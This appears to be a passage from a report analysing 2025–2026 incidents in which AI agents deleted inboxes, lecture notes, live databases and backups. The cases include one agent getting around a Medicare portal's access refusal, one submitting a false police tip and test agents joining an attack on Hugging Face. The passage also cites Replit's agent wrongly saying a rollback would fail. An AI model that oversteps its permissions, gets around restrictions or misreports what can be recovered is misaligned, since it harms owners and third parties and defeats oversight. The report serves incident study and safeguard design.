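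Before release, the director watches the whole film, and someone else compares its images, music and voices with the licences and consent records. Software checks that the final export still has its credentials and watermark. A staff member then uploads the film and checks the public copy, because the platform may have removed the metadata. If the agent later proposes paying €50 to promote the trailer, it needs both approvals.

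## Incident reports: what has gone wrong in each category

Incident reports describe mistakes that have happened, not just the possible ones that the limits proposed for the five example tasks guard against. A well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and shows what led to it, such as a lost instruction or a key left where an agent could use it. It does not show how often the failure happens, because companies rarely publish how many jobs ended well. Ten reports of deleted databases could mean one deletion per thousand jobs or one per ten million.

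Reports also often get details wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 253 reports of agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The researchers' software compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own account. It confirmed 168 as originally recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, date or model name. Two reports conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

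### A deleted inbox and a year of lecture notes

Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for several weeks before connecting it to her main one in February 2026. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. It deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

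Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a problem with working memory. OpenClaw had compacted its context, replacing earlier text with a shorter version, and her instruction was lost. The test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good behaviour there were weak evidence that OpenClaw would behave well in the larger one.

Yue wanted an approval gate but had only given the agent an instruction. A mail tool without a delete function would have prevented the loss, no matter what text the model had dropped. The permissions proposed for the family trip rule out deleting mail for this reason. A stop control on her phone would have reduced the damage. Many mail services keep deleted messages for a while, so an owner who notices quickly can often recover them.

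Later in 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he came back to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox, so he lost only time. The task required permission to edit documents but not to delete them, and Claude could have worked on a copy of the folder.

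Neither case involved an attacker, and a limit on sending, the top-ranked safeguard for personal agents in theory, would not have helped either owner. Two cases are too few to overturn that ranking, but personal agents also need a separate limit on deletion.

### A company's live database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building with it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent could reach the live database because development and the live site shared it. This counts as an enterprise case because the agent changed business records.

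The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025), and wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked. But the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". Anyone who used such summaries to count severe incidents would misclassify this one.

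Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The company began separating development and live databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. NDTV reports that Masad also promised a refund and an investigation. Separate databases would have prevented the loss, because an agent that can reach only a development copy cannot delete live records, even if it misreads its instructions.

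### Deletions in live infrastructure

In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on a Claude model, deleted the production database of a start-up called PocketOS. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Smith (2026) reports in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the code and used it to reach the database. The agent also deleted the backups.

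The published accounts conflict on some points. Smith, writing on a community blog, describes a key for Amazon's cloud, while Tom's Hardware says the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, a different hosting company. Mallett wrongly calls Cursor an Anthropic product. In every version, the agent had far more access than a routine task needed. Keeping the key out of the code would have prevented the deletion, and backups under a separate account would have limited the damage. The agent's apology is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can write a plausible explanation of an action without any record of what led to it.

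The second infrastructure case is disputed. In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times also reported a second outage that involved Amazon's AI tools.

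Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said a brief interruption affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event "entirely false". It told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

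The two accounts of the December event can be reconciled. Amazon's statement disputes the cause of the interruption but does not deny that Kiro made the change. The broad role made a deletion possible, and the agent's choice would explain why it happened. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but most would hesitate to do that to a live service. Under either account, a role without permission to delete environments would have prevented the interruption. Amazon instead added mandatory peer review for access to live systems, among other safeguards.

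On theoretical grounds, staged changes and fast rollback ranked above human approval for infrastructure agents, but that ranking fits restarts and new software versions better than deletions like these. Agents should either have no permission to make such deletions or need a person's approval each time.

### Agents under test on public websites

Some incidents in 2026 came from agents that developers were still training or testing. In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, says that the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, refused it some information, the agent got around the restriction.

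OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords. The company told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The disclosure is irreversible, but what the agent read was not very sensitive.

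The slow response was a more serious failure. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The agency noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

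OpenAI could have limited the agent to approved public pages and ended the run when a site refused access. An alert at that point would also have saved months. The portal had a weakness that a human attacker might have found, and the minister responsible has asked staff to move its data to a better-protected platform.

On 18 July, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says the agent's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention ordinary forms. Read-only access would have prevented the submission. Anthropic said that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". False tips can still waste officers' time, and the police called the two-month delay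 in detecting and reporting this one unacceptable.

In the largest such case, in July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents were exchanging messages during a security test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that agents under test can affect outside systems and that many agents can fail in the same way.

### Why scientific and creative cases are rare

In the best-known creative case, an AI agent may not have been at fault. In autumn 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* until 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports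 that TV4 first said it knew nothing about AI, then said no independently acting agent was involved, and finally, after an investigation, blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 has not released the details of its investigation. An agent and an employee could both be responsible, if the employee gave the agent the wrong command. The backup failed in either case, so the editors have to cut the whole season again from the raw footage. A tested backup would have saved their work whoever deleted it. Wang and colleagues count this as one of the two reports that conflicted with their sources, so it is good evidence about backups but not about agents.

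None of the ten settings in their catalogue is scientific or creative. Low use is enough to explain this if use is measured by downloads, but not if it is measured by Claude API usage. The catalogue has 199 incidents that met the conditions for rebuilding them, including that an agent's own action caused harm or served an attacker. If incidents were proportional to downloads in Stein's census of public tools, about two of the 199 would be scientific and fewer than one creative. If they were proportional to Claude API usage, about nine would be scientific and about thirteen creative.

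Some of the difference probably comes from how researchers define and sort incidents. The catalogue groups incidents mostly by product type, so if a chemist's coding agent deleted measurements, that would count as a coding agent incident. The Medicare agent was collecting evidence for a research question, which makes it a borderline scientific case. An incident must also involve an action through a tool, so a false finding that misleads other researchers may not qualify. Such errors tend to appear as disputes and corrections, as with the A-Lab's materials.

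Harm may also be rarer, since most scientific and creative agents work on simulations and drafts. Incidents are probably reported less often too. Yue and Lemkin described their accidents publicly, but a studio whose agent lost a season of a show would have reasons to keep quiet. People affected by an agent may not know that one was responsible, because most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not identify themselves as AI by default. Less use and narrow definitions are the best-supported explanations. We cannot tell from the evidence how much is due to less harm and how much to less reporting.

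### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

A report that blames a shared database makes a causal claim, and Wang and colleagues tested 96 incidents for such claims. They rebuilt each one offline in two versions that were meant to differ only in the hazard the report blames. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is then

effect = *P*(harm | hazard present) − *P*(harm | hazard removed)

where *P* is the share of runs that end in harm. In the Replit case, one version let the agent's software tests use the live database, and the other gave the tests a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs without it. This supports the shared database as the cause, though it cannot prove what happened in Lemkin's session.

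Across 108 rebuilds, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% without it. These models reproduced the harm in only 57 of the rebuilds. The 89% reproduction rate that Wang and colleagues report is generous because it includes 39 successes that required older or weaker models, more turns or changes to the rebuild. Some reports therefore describe mistakes that current models no longer make. For example, a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer was reproduced only with an older and weaker model.

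Every run puts the hazard in the agent's way, so these rates measure how often agents cause harm when they meet a hazard, not how often accidents happen in ordinary use. If one job in 10,000 contained such a hazard and agents caused harm in a quarter of those jobs, one job in 40,000 would end in harm. Nobody has measured how often real jobs contain these hazards, and it can't be worked out from the growth in reports. The catalogue's incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but the number of people using agents also grew, and journalists had more reason to look for failures.

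A rebuild can also test a different route from the one the real agent took. In 14 of 15 runs of the Medicare version, the models entered the restricted area using a sign-in saved in the browser. According to OpenAI's notice, the real agent used no private account or password. The rebuild shows that agents readily use access they happen to have, but it is little evidence of how this breach occurred.

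The rebuilds are better evidence about safeguards. When a user had to confirm actions, none of the five models caused harm. However, the user was simulated and approved only what the task had asked for, so a tired employee would do worse. Harm also fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, when each tool result was followed by a warning that named the danger and its consequence. With notes of the same length that did not mention the danger, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. Replit's agent could have been warned in this way that its tests would erase live records, but only if somebody had already recognised the danger.

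### Causes across the cases

The table compares the eight main cases. It includes the television season only under recovery, because the role of an agent there is disputed.

| Cause | Cases | Limit that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Excess permission | Inbox, lecture notes, Replit, PocketOS, Amazon, Medicare, police tip | Only the access the task needs, with no right to delete or submit by default |
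| Missing approval | Inbox, lecture notes, Replit, PocketOS, police tip | A gate in the tool itself |
| Shared credentials or systems | Replit, PocketOS, Amazon | Separate accounts and databases for development and live work |
| No tested recovery | PocketOS, television season | Backups the agent cannot reach, and rehearsed restoration |
| Untrusted input | None | Separation of instructions from data |

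Excess permission appears in almost all of these incidents, partly because an agent can't do harm without the access to do it, so in hindsight any accident can look like a case of too much permission. A stricter test is whether the task needed the access. Renumbering pages does not require permission to delete files, and building an application does not require access to the live database. The Medicare agent did need to visit government websites, but it lacked a limit on what it could do there.

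Yue and Lemkin had both told their agents to get approval, but nothing enforced the instruction. The Amazon case is less clear. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and if it did so here, an engineer may have approved the deletion and might have approved a second request too. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a security company that sells tools for controlling agents, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian summary of the research, Cyera thinks mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company incidents it studied. The Amazon case weakens that estimate, which assumes that reviewers understand what they are approving.

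The outcome of each case depended mostly on whether the data could be recovered. Baude and Lemkin got their files and records back, while TV4's editors have to repeat months of work. Lemkin did not know that the rollback would work, and he might have given up if he had believed the agent. People with ordinary files therefore need to practise recovering them as much as engineers do, and should not rely on the agent to tell them what is recoverable.

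None of the eight cases involved untrusted input, although it dominates security research. Researchers demonstrated 89 of the catalogue's incidents on real products, and 76 of those were prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents that did real harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The contrast is sharpest for enterprise agents. Untrusted instructions were the main cause in 15 of their 17 incidents, but at most two of those 15 can have done real harm.

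The press has covered few successful prompt injection attacks, perhaps partly because researchers report the flaws before criminals use them and newer models resist more of the attacks. But leaks are also harder to notice than deletions. An owner notices within minutes that an inbox is missing, but may never find out that it was copied. OpenAI found the Medicare breach almost two months later, and only by searching old records. The reports therefore probably overrepresent deletions and underrepresent leaks, so a company should not drop its defences against prompt injection because of the limited coverage.
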